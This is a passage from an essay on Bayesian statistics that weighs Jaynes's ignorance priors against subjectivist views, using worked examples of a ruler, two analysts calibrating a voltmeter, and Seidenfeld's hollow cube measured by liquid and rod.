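A critic can still ask what use the idea of complete ignorance is if no real measurer passes the test for it. Jaynes responds by comparing it to Euclid's points and to zero in arithmetic. He answers the complaint that the idea is vague by arguing that no full theory of inference can avoid it, so the task is to define it precisely.

The comparison with geometry is partly fair, but an idealization also has to be close enough to the actual case. A surveyor can treat a house as a point on a map of the country but not on a plan of its garden. For the page measured twice, treating the ruler's error as wholly unknown makes the 99.9% interval 27 times as wide as D'Agostini's prior does, and the 50% interval less than half as wide. With ten readings instead of two, this idealization would do little harm. The comparison with zero is weaker, because arithmetic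 has only one zero, while the two ways of changing the thermometer problem gave two priors for complete ignorance, 1/σ and 1/σ².

Jaynes concedes, with his example of the atom and the galaxy, that complete ignorance is an idealization, since people always know something about location and scale. The changes that make no difference to them are therefore limited in range. Within the range of their ignorance, he maintains that the invariance argument still applies and the prior must still have the form 1/σ. Nuclear TALENT, a training programme for nuclear physicists, teaches the rule with a prior of 1/x inside the allowed range and zero outside it.

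Limiting the range of σ makes the page example much less absurd. If σ lies between 0.1 and 10 mm, the 99.9% interval shrinks from ±95 mm to ±9.7 mm. An upper limit of 5 mm gives ±5.7 mm, and one of 100 mm gives ±41 mm if the lower limit is 0.01 mm. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which the invariance argument does not determine. That limit has to come from what the person knows about rulers, which is the kind of knowledge D'Agostini wants them to use from the start.

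The invariance argument also does not hold exactly inside the range. It requires that a change of scale make no difference, but doubling an error of 8 mm takes it past the 10 mm limit, which is impossible. Such edge effects matter little for most values if the range covers twenty powers of ten, but a plausible range for a ruler covers only one or two, so every value is fairly close to an edge.

Jaynes (1996), in *Probability Theory*, allows infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones. By that standard, the full 1/σ prior represents the limit of priors over wider and wider ranges of σ. The 99.9% interval for the page approaches ±95 mm, but slowly, and is still only ±82 mm when σ is capped at one metre. The limit is well defined, but it is not a good approximation for anyone familiar with rulers.

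### Ignorance as a baseline

Jaynes preferred another reply, that the 1/σ prior doesn't have to describe anyone's actual knowledge. He called it a "pre-prior" that "does not strictly represent any realistic state of knowledge". It provides a baseline for building a realistic prior from definite information.

The method is maximum entropy. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads its weight, and Jaynes's rule is to choose, among all distributions that agree with the stated information, the one with the highest entropy. With a finite list of possibilities, the rule needs nothing more. For a continuous quantity, the usual formula −∫ p ln p gives different answers depending on whether one works with σ or σ². Jaynes therefore measures the spread relative to a baseline m:

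H = −∫ p(σ) ln[p(σ)/m(σ)] dσ.

If the information fixes the average values of some functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the distribution with the highest entropy has the form

p(σ) ∝ m(σ) exp(λ₁f₁(σ) + λ₂f₂(σ) + …),

where the information determines the constants λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If a person knows only that σ lies in a certain range, the exponential factor drops out and the prior is the baseline itself, cut off at the ends. This is why Jaynes needs a prior for complete ignorance even though he agrees that nobody is completely ignorant.

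D'Agostini's description of the ruler fits this scheme. Take the 1/σ baseline, and suppose the information is that ln σ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. These two facts fix the averages of ln σ and (ln σ)², and the rule gives

p(σ) ∝ (1/σ) exp(−(ln σ)²/(2 × 0.4²)).

This is D'Agostini's own prior. With the same information about the ruler, Jaynes gets the same interval of ±3.5 mm, so the carpenter has no reason to laugh at his result.

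The agreement owes little to the 1/σ baseline. A flat baseline, or any other power of σ, would give the same prior here, because the extra power can be absorbed into the constant that multiplies ln σ. The two numbers, 0 and 0.4, determine the prior, and someone has to supply them. Jaynes admits only information that he calls testable, meaning that there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed prior agrees with it. Hearing that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100 is his example of information that tells us something but is too vague to use. A carpenter's feeling that 1 mm is normal and 2 mm no great surprise is also too vague until somebody turns it into numbers. The numbers might come from calibration records. Otherwise a person has to consult their own opinion, as subjectivists recommend.

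The baseline matters more when there is less information, and the 1/σ baseline can then fail to give a usable prior. Suppose a person knows only that the expected value of σ is 1 mm. With the 1/σ baseline, the formula gives (1/σ)e^(−λσ), whose total weight is infinite for every λ because of the weight near zero. The method therefore produces no prior until the person adds more information, such as a lower limit for σ. A flat baseline would give the ordinary exponential prior e^(−σ). Jaynes could say that this was too little information, but a rough average is the kind of thing people know about an instrument. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), the final version of the chapter that D'Agostini was answering, calls turning prior information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

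### Numbers without a ruler

The page example is persuasive because everyone knows roughly how accurate rulers are. If an analyst finds the numbers 296.9 and 297.2 in a file with no units and no description of the instrument, they could be temperatures, voltages or times. An interval of ±95 units is much less ridiculous here, because the analyst has no experience of the instrument with which to rule out large errors. But complete ignorance is hard to find even in a case designed to produce it, because whoever recorded tenths probably trusted the instrument to about a tenth of a unit, which makes a typical error of 100 units unlikely.

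Large ignorance of scale is easier to find, and D'Agostini allows for it. For more sophisticated measurements of a positive quantity whose order of magnitude is unknown, he suggests a prior that is normal in ln μ or, in the limit, constant in ln μ. He also expects the error to be roughly proportional to the quantity, so he puts a separate prior on the ratio v = σ/μ. A reading is then x = μ(1 + vz), where z is a standard normal error. For any given v, doubling μ doubles both the mean and the spread of the readings, so μ is a scale parameter in Jaynes's sense. D'Agostini's limiting prior, proportional to 1/μ, is therefore the prior Jaynes derives from complete ignorance, although D'Agostini offers it as an approximation to a very vague opinion.

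## Two analysts with different opinions: the objection that induction does not need ignorance

Even if complete ignorance of a scale is a consistent idea, subjectivists see no use for it, because in their account learning only revises existing opinions.

### Learning as revision

De Finetti set out the theory behind this view in two papers. The first, from 1931, makes coherence the only requirement on a person's probabilities. The second, from 1937, adds a judgement of symmetry called exchangeability. A series of readings is exchangeable for someone if the order of the readings makes no difference to the odds they would give. De Finetti proved that a person who judges an endless series exchangeable must bet as if the readings were independent draws from one unknown distribution, with a prior over that distribution. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical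 finance and machine learning* (2026), which restates the theory, concludes that Bayesian statistics follows from coherence together with exchangeability. The British statistician Dennis Lindley argued similarly in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (1990) that the Bayesian view results once coherence is required.

Jaynes starts with a prior on σ and derives from it what readings to expect. De Finetti's proof instead starts with a person's odds on the readings and treats the prior on σ as a way of summarizing them, so someone with no odds to offer on any reading has nothing for a prior to summarize.

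### Two opinions about one voltmeter

Suppose two analysts want to know the typical error σ of a voltmeter. They test it on a source whose voltage they know, so they see each error directly, and they agree that the errors are normal with mean zero. The first analyst expects a typical error of about 1 mV and the second expects about 4 mV. Each expresses this opinion as a scaled inverse-chi-square distribution on the variance:

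p(σ²) ∝ (σ²)^−(ν/2 + 1) exp(−νs²/(2σ²)).

Here s is the typical error the analyst expects, and ν, the number of degrees of freedom, measures how firmly they expect it. Both analysts have ν = 4. The first analyst is then 95% sure that σ is between 0.6 and 2.9 mV, and the second that it is between 2.4 and 11.5 mV.

After n readings with a mean square error of S, the likelihood is proportional to (σ²)^(−n/2) exp(−nS/(2σ²)). Multiplying it by the prior gives another density of the same form, with ν + n degrees of freedom and the scale

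√[(νs² + nS)/(ν + n)].

The new variance is a weighted average of the variance the analyst expected and the variance of the readings, and the analyst's opinion counts as much as four readings. The log-uniform prior is the case ν = 0, where the readings have all the weight.

Suppose the root-mean-square error is 2 mV, so that S = 4, however many readings the analysts take. The table gives the updated scale in millivolts, followed by the probability that σ exceeds 3 mV, which would make the meter too poor to use.

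| Readings | First analyst | Second analyst | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2%) | 4.00 (87%) | none |
| 2 | 1.41 (3%) | 3.46 (76%) | 2.00 (36%) |
| 10 | 1.77 (1%) | 2.73 (36%) | 2.00 (7%) |
| 100 | 1.97 (under 0.01%) | 2.11 (under 0.01%) | 2.00 (under 0.01%) |

The two analysts began with opposite views of the meter, and after 100 readings they agree that it is good enough, although neither was ever ignorant of σ. Subjectivists explain scientific agreement in the same way.

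Both analysts could also have placed bets from the start. The first analyst gives a 1.6% probability that the first error will exceed 4 mV, and the second gives 37%. The log-uniform prior is improper, so it gives no odds on the first error.

The agreement depends on how firmly the analysts hold their opinions. If both had started with ν = 40, they would need 100 readings to agree as closely as they do after ten in the table. An analyst who was certain that σ is below 1.5 mV would never accept a higher value, since Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability of zero. Savage and colleagues stress this limit. R. A. Fisher argued in 1934 that if large samples make prior opinions irrelevant, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage thought this was a mistake, because opinions converge at different speeds and some possible opinions are still far apart however much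 evidence there is.

An analyst who happened to expect a typical error of 2 mV would also get 2.00 in every row, so the constant 2.00 in the last column does not show that the log-uniform prior gives the right answer early.

### When the prior stops mattering

Savage wanted to know when a person can ignore the details of their own prior. He called the situation in which they can "precise measurement", and in 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage presented it to psychologists as the principle of "stable estimation".

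His example is again the potato. Someone holding it may be unable to state a prior for its weight, but if they learned that it weighed either 146 or 147 g, they would give nearly even odds. From similar comparisons, they might conclude that their prior varies by at most a few per cent over any 10 g between 100 and 300 g, and that its value anywhere is at most about 1,000 times its lowest value in that range. They then weigh the potato on a balance with a standard deviation of 1 g and read 174.3 g.

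Within 5 g of the reading, the prior is nearly constant, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled. Farther away, the likelihood is almost zero, and even a prior 1,000 times as high would leave a probability of less than 0.1% that the weight is there. The person can therefore say that the weight is normally distributed around 174.3 g with a standard deviation of 1 g, without having worked out their prior.

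This works because the prior is nearly constant where the likelihood is concentrated and not enormously higher anywhere else. Savage treats both conditions as facts about the person and the potato, and either can fail. Someone who weighed what may well be the same potato yesterday has a sharply peaked prior. If the peak is close to today's reading, the prior is not nearly constant there, and if the peak is 4 or 5 g away, the prior is too high elsewhere.

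Savage extends the method to an unknown variance. He says that, under favourable circumstances, a person's posterior for σ² after n readings will be close to the distribution of nS divided by a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom. That distribution is exactly the formal posterior from the 1/σ prior. A subjectivist can therefore report the same result as Jeffreys or Jaynes without claiming to have been ignorant.

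But stable estimation does not single out 1/σ. After 100 readings of the voltmeter, a flat prior on the variance gives a scale of 2.02 mV where 1/σ gives 2.00, a negligible difference. After two readings, the flat prior gives a posterior with an infinite total, so it can't be used to calculate probabilities. The choice between formal priors matters only when there are too few readings for stable estimation to apply.

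The conditions are also stricter than the table suggests. The 100 readings favour values of σ between about 1.7 and 2.4 mV. Over that range, the first analyst's prior density on the log σ scale falls by a factor of nearly three and the second's rises by a factor of about 60, so neither prior is close to constant. The analysts agree about whether to use the meter, but the upper ends of their 95% intervals still differ, at 2.28 and 2.44 mV.

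### Few readings

After two readings, the first analyst would use the meter and the second would throw it out. An objective Bayesian can fairly say that convergence after 100 readings does not help someone who must decide now, and that people most need guidance about priors when samples are small. Sosa and colleagues warn that a badly specified prior can substantially distort conclusions from small samples. They would use prior information where it exists, and a well-chosen default where data are limited and expert opinion is impractical to obtain.

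A default prior can also distort the conclusion. With two readings, the log-uniform prior gives a 36% probability that the meter is too poor to use. This figure lies between the two analysts' probabilities, but the calculation uses neither analyst's prior knowledge, so it is not a compromise between them. The log-uniform prior also gives a 95% interval for σ of 1.0 to 12.6 mV, which is wider than either analyst's interval.

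Goldstein (2006) and Berger (2006) debated the issue in *Bayesian Analysis*. Goldstein argues in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible method for many important practical problems. Berger recommends in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* that statisticians accept formal objective methods with confidence but treat casual ones with more caution. Kass (2006), commenting on both papers in *Kinds of Bayesians*, observes that the two would very likely reach similar conclusions from any given data set.

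Berger's evidence for standard priors in small samples comes from medicine. The probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease depends on three rates: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often it gives a false alarm. A psychiatrist named Mossman wanted an interval for that probability when each rate is estimated from limited data. Berger suggested giving each rate the prior from Jeffreys's general rule. In simulations with 20 observations for each rate, the resulting 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time, depending on the true rates. Intervals from a conventional method based on log odds missed between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time, and Berger reports that the Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average.

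As with the thermometer, these good average results don't show that the interval is right for a doctor who already knows that the disease is rare. Goldstein makes this point in his rejoinder, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006). He thinks it would be bizarre to prefer an analysis that ignores what he knows over a careful one that uses all of that knowledge, if the two disagree. He also expects careful subjective intervals to do better in the long run, because they will be shorter and better centred. Draper holds that diffuse priors sometimes help probabilities match frequencies and sometimes don't, in another comment in the debate, *Coherence and calibration*.

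Real experts may not be able to produce such careful opinions. Berger describes a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities, some with effectively no data. His team asked statistically sophisticated engineers for priors and had to train them extensively. At first the engineers were far too sure of themselves, and the priors of different experts almost never overlapped. The two analysts with the voltmeter disagree less, since their 95% ranges overlap slightly. Goldstein answers that a prior needs the same slow justification and checking as any other scientific model, and that simply asking an expert for one is not enough.

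Subjectivists do not see the disagreement after two readings as a problem. Two readings are weak evidence, so people who knew different things beforehand should still differ. Savage calls any theory that offers unjustified exactness "a false servant". Goldstein says that when the data do not dominate, no default prior has special status and reasonable people may disagree.

A harder problem arises when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, argues that nobody can hold an honest opinion about thousands of parameters at once. Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 voltmeters, each with its own σ, and an analyst with no reason to tell them apart gives every σ the same prior, independently of the others. This seemingly modest choice makes the analyst almost certain that the average σ of the first 500 meters is close to that of the last 500. That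 belief would be badly wrong if the laboratory had changed suppliers after the first 500. Ritov asks whether people are really committed to such implications of their priors.

His argument weakens the claim that everyone already has the prior they need, but it does not support ignorance priors. Ritov writes that a posterior without a genuine prior behind it is creation out of nothing, unless all reasonable priors lead to practically the same result. That exception is close to Savage's favourable case.

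### A common prior for public reports

A researcher who publishes a measurement writes for people with many different opinions. Berger argues that scientists turn to statistics largely for objective validation of their work, so the view that they ought to embrace subjective methods "falls on deaf ears", even if it is correct. A drug regulator will not want to start from the opinions of the scientists who know a new drug well, because most of them work for the company that wants to sell it.

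Kadane answers in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?* (2006) that authors who admit to a personal prior have to persuade readers that it is reasonable. He says that authors who call their prior objective are trying to "coerce you into consenting" without giving reasons. Goldstein reverses the drug example by supposing that very similar drugs have had bad effects. He doubts that a regulator who knew this would license the new drug for passing a test that ignored this evidence.

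A subjectivist would instead publish the range of conclusions that reasonable priors lead to. Goldstein would not object much to calling a result objective if every reasonable prior gave roughly the same one. For the voltmeter, publishing the range would mean printing the whole table. Readers would see that the conclusion about the meter depends on prior opinion after two or ten readings but not after 100. A report with only the log-uniform column would not show this, although a reader with a definite opinion could still work out their own answer from n and S.

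That column is still worth including for practical reasons. Berger recommends running a standard analysis alongside a subjective one. If the two differ a lot, the analyst should check whether the difference comes from something the expert believes or from a feature of the prior that nobody thought about. One such feature of the voltmeter priors is how quickly their density falls beyond 10 mV. Neither analyst has a view about this, and they chose the inverse-chi-square shape because it makes the updating easy.

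A common prior need not represent ignorance to do any of these jobs. In *Non-informative priors do not exist* (1997), a dialogue with Telba Irony and Nozer Singpurwalla, José Bernardo says that any prior reflects some form of knowledge. Bernardo invented reference priors, a widely used family of standard priors, and he describes them as a way to find out what someone could conclude if their prior knowledge were such that the data dominated the result. He adds that he would not always be prepared to bet on that conclusion, because his own beliefs may be quite different.

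Berger is nearly as cautious. The most ambitious aim he identifies for an objective Bayesian is a completely coherent objective method for learning from data, which he associates with Jeffreys and Jaynes. He thinks that this is unattainable and that a convention is often the best one can hope for. But people have to agree on a convention, and according to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), there is still no general consensus about which default priors are right, if any are. For a single scale parameter, there are few alternatives to the prior 1/σ, so agreement is feasible. Analysts would need a convention even if there were no such state as complete ignorance.

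### The regress

The most direct reply to the subjectivists is that present opinions must have come from somewhere. The second analyst expects errors of 4 mV, perhaps after using other meters of the same make. Before that they had another opinion, which rested on earlier experience. Bayes' theorem derives each opinion from the one before, so it cannot explain the first. Podobnik and Živko note that the theorem can update probabilities but cannot assign them, and they share Jaynes's view that inference naturally starts from complete ignorance.

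The formula for the two analysts seems to support this. An opinion with ν = 4 and s = 4 mV is exactly what someone would hold after starting from the log-uniform prior and seeing four errors with a root-mean-square size of 4 mV. Removing those four readings leaves the prior, 1/σ.

However, the same opinion could have arisen in other ways. Someone who began with a flat prior on the variance and then saw six errors with a root-mean-square size of about 3.3 mV would hold exactly the same opinion today. Working backwards leads to 1/σ only if one already knows to remove four readings. Most real opinions come from manuals, teachers, habit and half-remembered failures rather than a countable number of readings, so there is no definite likelihood to divide out.

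Subjectivists also deny that the regress has to end in ignorance. A chain of opinions may begin with something that was never a conclusion from evidence, such as an inherited expectation, and it may begin differently in different people. Subjectivists do not need to know how it began, because coherence constrains the opinions a person holds now and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising them.

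This answers the regress as a claim about history, but the regress is harder to answer as a claim about justification. If the first analyst's opinion is based only on temperament, then the figure of 1.41 mV after two readings is based partly on temperament too, and revising the opinion correctly does not remove that fault. Savage accepts this consequence because he thinks the demand for one right conclusion from given evidence is neither valid nor fruitful, but someone who wants more than coherence will find it hard to accept.

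The 1/σ prior, though, probably would not supply the missing justification. Everyone in the example assumed that the errors are normal. Savage regards such assumptions as opinions too, and seldom very serious ones. If the gap between the largest and second largest of 15 supposedly normal measurements were as wide as the gap between the second largest and the smallest, everyone concerned would start talking about a faulty reading, which shows that they had doubts about normality all along. Berger agrees that choices such as the model typically affect the answer much more than the prior on its parameters. Podobnik and Živko avoid the problem by stipulating that the form of the distribution is always known and only the parameter's value is in question. They therefore start from ignorance of one number within a model that somebody already accepts, and the regress can begin again with the model.

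### Whether equal information demands equal priors

Jaynes could give up the regress and rely instead on his demand that people with the same information assign the same prior, which Podobnik and Živko adopt as one of their basic rules of reasoning. Both sides agree that people with different information may have different priors, so the two analysts do not violate the rule if they have used different meters. The sides disagree about what happens after the analysts have told each other everything.

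Suppose the first analyst began with something close to a flat prior on the variance and then saw six small errors, whose squares add up to 4 mV². The second began with something close to the log-uniform prior and saw four large errors, whose squares add up to 64 mV². These histories produce exactly the opinions in the example. After the analysts exchange records, both have the same ten errors, whose squares add up to 68 mV², but the first analyst's scale is 2.9 mV and the second's is 2.6 mV. Jaynes would say that at least one of them has made a mistake. De Finetti or Savage would say that both are coherent and neither needs to correct anything.

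D'Agostini replies that no two people ever share the same information. His reply leaves this question open, but it means Jaynes can't use any actual disagreement to show that somebody broke the rule, because the other side can always point to some difference in background.

Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, go further and say that the choice of probabilities is not unique even for a single person, because no one's web of beliefs can ever be complete. QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which all probabilities, including those of quantum theory, are an individual's degrees of belief. They quote the physicist Markus Mueller, who thinks that the distinction between objective and personalist Bayesians is artificial. Mueller grants that people with different experiences may assign different probabilities, but he holds that the whole of a person's past experience,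 down to their name and memories, should fix their probabilities, since it is all they have to go on. Fuchs and Stacey answer that nobody ever possesses such a total.

Their reason depends partly on a view of physics that few objective Bayesians share, namely that the world itself may be incomplete. Berger offers more ordinary support for the same conclusion, though he means it as a criticism of subjectivists. He compares two ways of getting a prior from a scientist. One fits a prior to the quantiles the scientist gives for a parameter, and the other works back to a prior from the scientist's predictions of data. Berger expects the two priors to differ almost every time, although the scientist's information is the same.

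Jaynes would see this as a failure to apply the right rule for turning information into a prior. The demand for equal treatment is not such a rule, because the analysts would meet it whether they both used 1/σ or both used a flat prior on the variance.

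## A hollow cube: whether ignorance depends on the experiment

Jaynes's invariance argument is a rule for turning information into a prior. In 1979 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld described an object for which this rule gives two different priors. His paper, *Why I Am Not an Objective Bayesian*, criticized the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who had defended Jaynes's methods.

### Two ways to measure one cube

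An experimenter can measure the volume V of a hollow cube of unknown size by filling it with liquid and weighing the liquid. They can also measure its edge length L by cutting a rod to that length and weighing the rod. Each reading equals the true value plus a normal error with a known standard deviation.

In the liquid experiment, V is a location parameter, because a larger volume shifts the curve of possible readings without widening it. A prior that is invariant under such shifts must be flat in volume. The same argument applied to the rod experiment gives a prior that is flat in edge length.

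The two priors conflict because V = L³. A small range dL of the edge corresponds to a range dV = 3L²dL of the volume, so a prior flat in volume gives an edge of 3 cm nine times the probability density of an edge of 1 cm.

| Prior | Weight on 1 to 8 cm³ (edge 1 to 2 cm) | Weight on 8 to 27 cm³ (edge 2 to 3 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in volume | 7 | 19 |
| Flat in edge | 1 | 1 |
| Log-uniform | 2.08 | 1.22 |

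*Only the ratio within each row matters.*

Jeffreys's general rule gives a flat prior in edge for the rod and a flat prior in volume for the liquid, although the person knows exactly as much about the cube before one weighing as before the other. The difference comes from the experiments and not from the old problem of choosing a label for the unknown, since for each experiment the rule gives the same answer whether an analyst works with edge or volume.

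### The order of the weighings

Suppose the balance's error has a standard deviation of 4 g. The water that fills the cube weighs 8 g, which indicates a volume of 8 cm³, give or take 4 cm³. The rod has a mass of 8 g per centimetre and weighs 16 g, which indicates an edge of 2 cm, give or take 0.5 cm. The two estimates agree exactly, because a cube with a 2 cm edge has a volume of 8 cm³.

Let A(L) be the likelihood from the water and B(L) the likelihood from the rod, both as functions of the edge L. Someone who weighs the water first starts with a prior that is flat in volume, then uses the posterior as the prior for the rod, so their final density for the edge is proportional to L²A(L)B(L). Someone who weighs the rod first starts with a prior that is flat in the edge, and their final density is proportional to A(L)B(L). The extra factor of L² favours larger cubes. The table shows the resulting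 probability that the edge is longer than 2 cm.

| Prior | Water only | Rod only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in volume | 51% | 69% | 54% |
| Flat in edge | 32% | 50% | 42% |
| Log-uniform, edge above 0.001 cm | 11% | 39% | 36% |

The person who begins with the water goes from 51% to 54%, and the person who begins with the rod goes from 50% to 42%. Both have the same two readings and no other information, but they disagree about whether the cube is more likely larger or smaller than 2 cm.

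Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by each likelihood in turn, so for a fixed prior the order of the experiments makes no difference. The order matters here only because the first experiment determines the prior. This dependence on order violates Jaynes's own requirement that people with the same information assign the same probabilities.

Using the same flat prior for both experiments would restore agreement, but the analyst would have to give up the invariance argument for one of them, along with the match between probabilities and frequencies. In repeated measurements, the rod's reading falls short of the true edge half the time. The prior that is flat in edge gives a 50% probability that this reading is too short, while the prior that is flat in volume gives 69%.

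The two flat priors conflict even when their total weights are finite. If the edge cannot exceed 3 cm, the probability that it is below 1 cm is 33% under the prior flat in edge length and 4% under the prior flat in volume.

The disagreement has little practical effect when the measurements are good. If both errors were a tenth as large, the factor L² would hardly vary over the plausible edge lengths, and the two people would differ by only about one percentage point. But we can't defend the claim that a prior represents a definite state of knowledge by saying that the prior makes no difference.

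### Older puzzles about size

Philosophers had already used examples about size to attack the principle of indifference. In a well-known version, a factory makes cubes with edges between 0 and 1 foot long. The probability that a cube's edge is under half a foot is 1/2 if the prior is flat in edge length, 1/4 if it is flat in face area and 1/8 if it is flat in volume.

The log-uniform prior gives the same answer for all three descriptions because, as in Jeffreys's argument from powers, edge, area and volume are powers of one another. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 feet, it gives a probability of ln 2/ln 3, or 63%, that the edge is under 2 feet. The probability that the volume is under 8 cubic feet is ln 8/ln 27, which is the same number. For the original factory, the prior gives no answer until someone specifies a smallest possible cube, because the range below half a foot has infinite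 weight.

The puzzle of wine and water, which comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, has a more convincing symmetry. In the version that Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, works through, a glass contains a mixture in which the ratio x of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, 1/x, then lies between 1/2 and 2 as well. A prior that is flat in x gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine, and a prior that is flat in 1/x gives 1/3. Exchanging the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other, so Norton requires the same function p for both ratios:

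p(1/x)(1/x) = p(x)x.

The log-uniform prior p(x) = 1/(x ln 4) satisfies this equation and gives the natural answer, 1/2. But so do many other priors. Norton points out that one can choose the density between 1 and 2 freely and then use the equation to get the density between 1/2 and 1. Exchanging the words therefore fixes the probability that there is more water than wine, but not whether the mixture is probably close to equal. In von Mises's original version, where the ratio runs from 1 to 2, the exchange can't be used even for this, because it changes the range.

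The agreement also holds only between quantities that are powers of one another, up to a constant factor. The wine's share of the whole mixture lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and a log-uniform prior on that share gives a 58% probability that there is more water than wine. Someone who favours the log-uniform prior therefore has to say why the ratio is the right quantity to use. Cubes are easier in this respect because their usual measures of size are all powers of the edge length, up to a constant factor.

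### Does the log-uniform prior settle the matter?

An objective Bayesian could use the log-uniform prior for both of Seidenfeld's experiments. The edge and the volume would then have consistent priors, and the order of the weighings would not matter. Jeffreys's rule for a positive unknown gives this prior. But Jaynes did not think being positive was enough, as his example of θ − 1/θ showed. In both experiments the cube's size enters the distribution of the data as a location parameter, so the derivation that supports 1/σ for a ruler's typical error does not apply.

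One could object that size is not a true location parameter, because it has a natural zero and a cube cannot have a negative edge. This is a reasonable doubt about the flat priors, but the log-uniform prior would still need an argument of its own. A change of unit does not supply one here. Switching from centimetres to inches rescales the known error s of the rod measurement along with the edge, and the strict equation becomes

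f(L, s) = a f(aL, as).

Its solutions have the form (1/L)k(L/s), where k can be any function. The prior is log-uniform if k is constant and flat if k(L/s) is proportional to L/s. Knowing the size of the error gives us a length to compare the cube with, so indifference to units no longer determines the prior.

Norton also objects to Jaynes's argument from units that the two observers with different watches are not in the same state of knowledge, because they know how their units are related. If one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the first will get a number one sixtieth as large. Norton accepts that this asymmetry may seem too slight to matter, but says that Jaynes is then relying on plausibility and not on a perfect symmetry. The asymmetry between edge and volume is greater, because exchanging "edge" and "volume" turns a true statement about cubes into a false one, whereas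 exchanging "water" and "wine" leaves a true description of the glass.

With Seidenfeld's data, the log-uniform prior also leaves infinite weight near zero after the water reading, because a normal error of fixed size gives some likelihood even to a cube with almost no volume. The table avoids this with a minimum edge of 0.001 cm. With the water reading alone, the probability that the edge exceeds 2 cm is then 11%, and lowering the minimum to 0.00001 cm reduces it to 7%. Once the rod reading is included, the minimum barely affects the result, because that reading makes tiny cubes very unlikely.

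The log-uniform prior would work for both experiments if the balance's error were a fixed percentage of the weight, as in D'Agostini's treatment of positive quantities. Edge and volume would then both be scale parameters, and Jaynes's argument would give 1/L for one experiment and 1/V for the other, which are the same prior. Whether ignorance of the cube's size has one consistent representation would therefore depend on the kind of error the balance makes, which is not a fact about the cube.

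### The full statement of the problem

Jaynes could have replied with a view he already held eleven years before Seidenfeld's paper, that "complete ignorance" alone is too vague to define a problem. He also held that if a problem has a definite solution, the solution must not depend on any circumstance the problem's statement leaves open. On this view, "estimate the size of a cube about which you know nothing" is incomplete. The liquid experiment and the rod experiment complete it in different ways, so they are different problems and may have different priors. Rosenkrantz, who answered Seidenfeld in the same issue of *Theory and Decision*, likewise appeals to the full statement of the problem.

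Jaynes's main example was a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The puzzle is to find the probability that a randomly drawn chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) gives the answer as 1/2 if the distance between the centres of the chord and the circle is uniformly distributed, 1/3 if the angles where the chord meets the circumference are, and 1/4 if the chord's centre is uniformly distributed over the circle's area. Jaynes noticed that the problem does not state the circle's exact position. He argued that if moving the circle slightly must leave the answer unchanged, the answer is 1/2.

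The full statement may settle less than Jaynes thought. The R-bloggers post *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) discusses a paper in which Alon Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from Jaynes's principle, each time assuming indifference to rotation, scale and position. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, classifies Jaynes's solution as an attempt to make an ill-posed problem well posed, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle of indifference.

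The reply works for the cube as long as the person performs only one experiment. With both weighings, the full statement contains two location parameters, edge and volume, but each determines the other. Adding 1 cm to the edge adds 7 cm³ to a cube whose edge is 1 cm and 19 cm³ to one whose edge is 2 cm, so no single shift of the liquid readings corresponds to a shift of the rod readings. A prior that is unchanged by shifts in volume therefore cannot also be unchanged by shifts in edge. *The Well-Posed Problem* remarks that transformation groups can make a problem "even overdetermined", and requiring both invariances would overdetermine this one.

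Jaynes allowed that his methods might not apply to every problem. For a continuous unknown, he required a statement of the problem that suggests a definite set of transformations. The pair of weighings doesn't meet that condition, so he could consistently say that his theory gives no prior for the combined problem. But someone who has weighed only the water does have a prior under his theory, and may not know that anyone will cut a rod tomorrow. When the rod reading arrives, they must either update as usual and disagree with the person who began with the rod, or discard a posterior they had reached correctly.

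Appealing to the full statement therefore saves the rule from contradiction by giving up the idea that a person's ignorance is only about the cube's size. Their ignorance would be about the cube as measured by a particular instrument. Norton doubts that a person can rely on a privileged description in this way, because they may be too ignorant to know which description is privileged. In Seidenfeld's case, they know this only after choosing an experiment.

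### Priors that belong to an experiment

Bernardo openly accepts this dependence in his reference priors. In the dialogue by Bernardo and colleagues, he explains that the more a person already knows, the less they can expect to learn from data. For a given experiment and one unknown, the reference prior maximizes the missing information, which is the information that the experiment's data could be expected to add. Under the usual smoothness conditions, this is the prior from Jeffreys's general rule, so it is flat in volume for the liquid and flat in edge for the rod, as in Seidenfeld's case.

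Bernardo would not treat the posterior from one experiment's reference prior as the starting point for another experiment. If the experiment changes, he expects the prior to change. For the two weighings together, the Fisher information about the edge is the sum of what each provides. Since the volume changes by 3L² for each unit of edge, the prior is proportional to

√(1/s² + 9L⁴/t²),

where s is the standard deviation of the edge measurement and t that of the volume measurement. With s = 0.5 cm and t = 4 cm³, this prior gives a probability of 50% that the edge exceeds 2 cm, between the 42% and 54% from the two orders of weighing. Everyone who analyses the pair in this way gets the same answer.

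That answer is sensible, but the prior is a strange description of anybody's beliefs about a cube. The prior density is 3.3 times as high at an edge of 3 cm as at 1 cm, and this ratio depends on the accuracy of the balances, which has no effect on the size of the cube. Weighing only the water more accurately would move the ratio towards 9, and weighing only the rod more accurately would move it towards 1.

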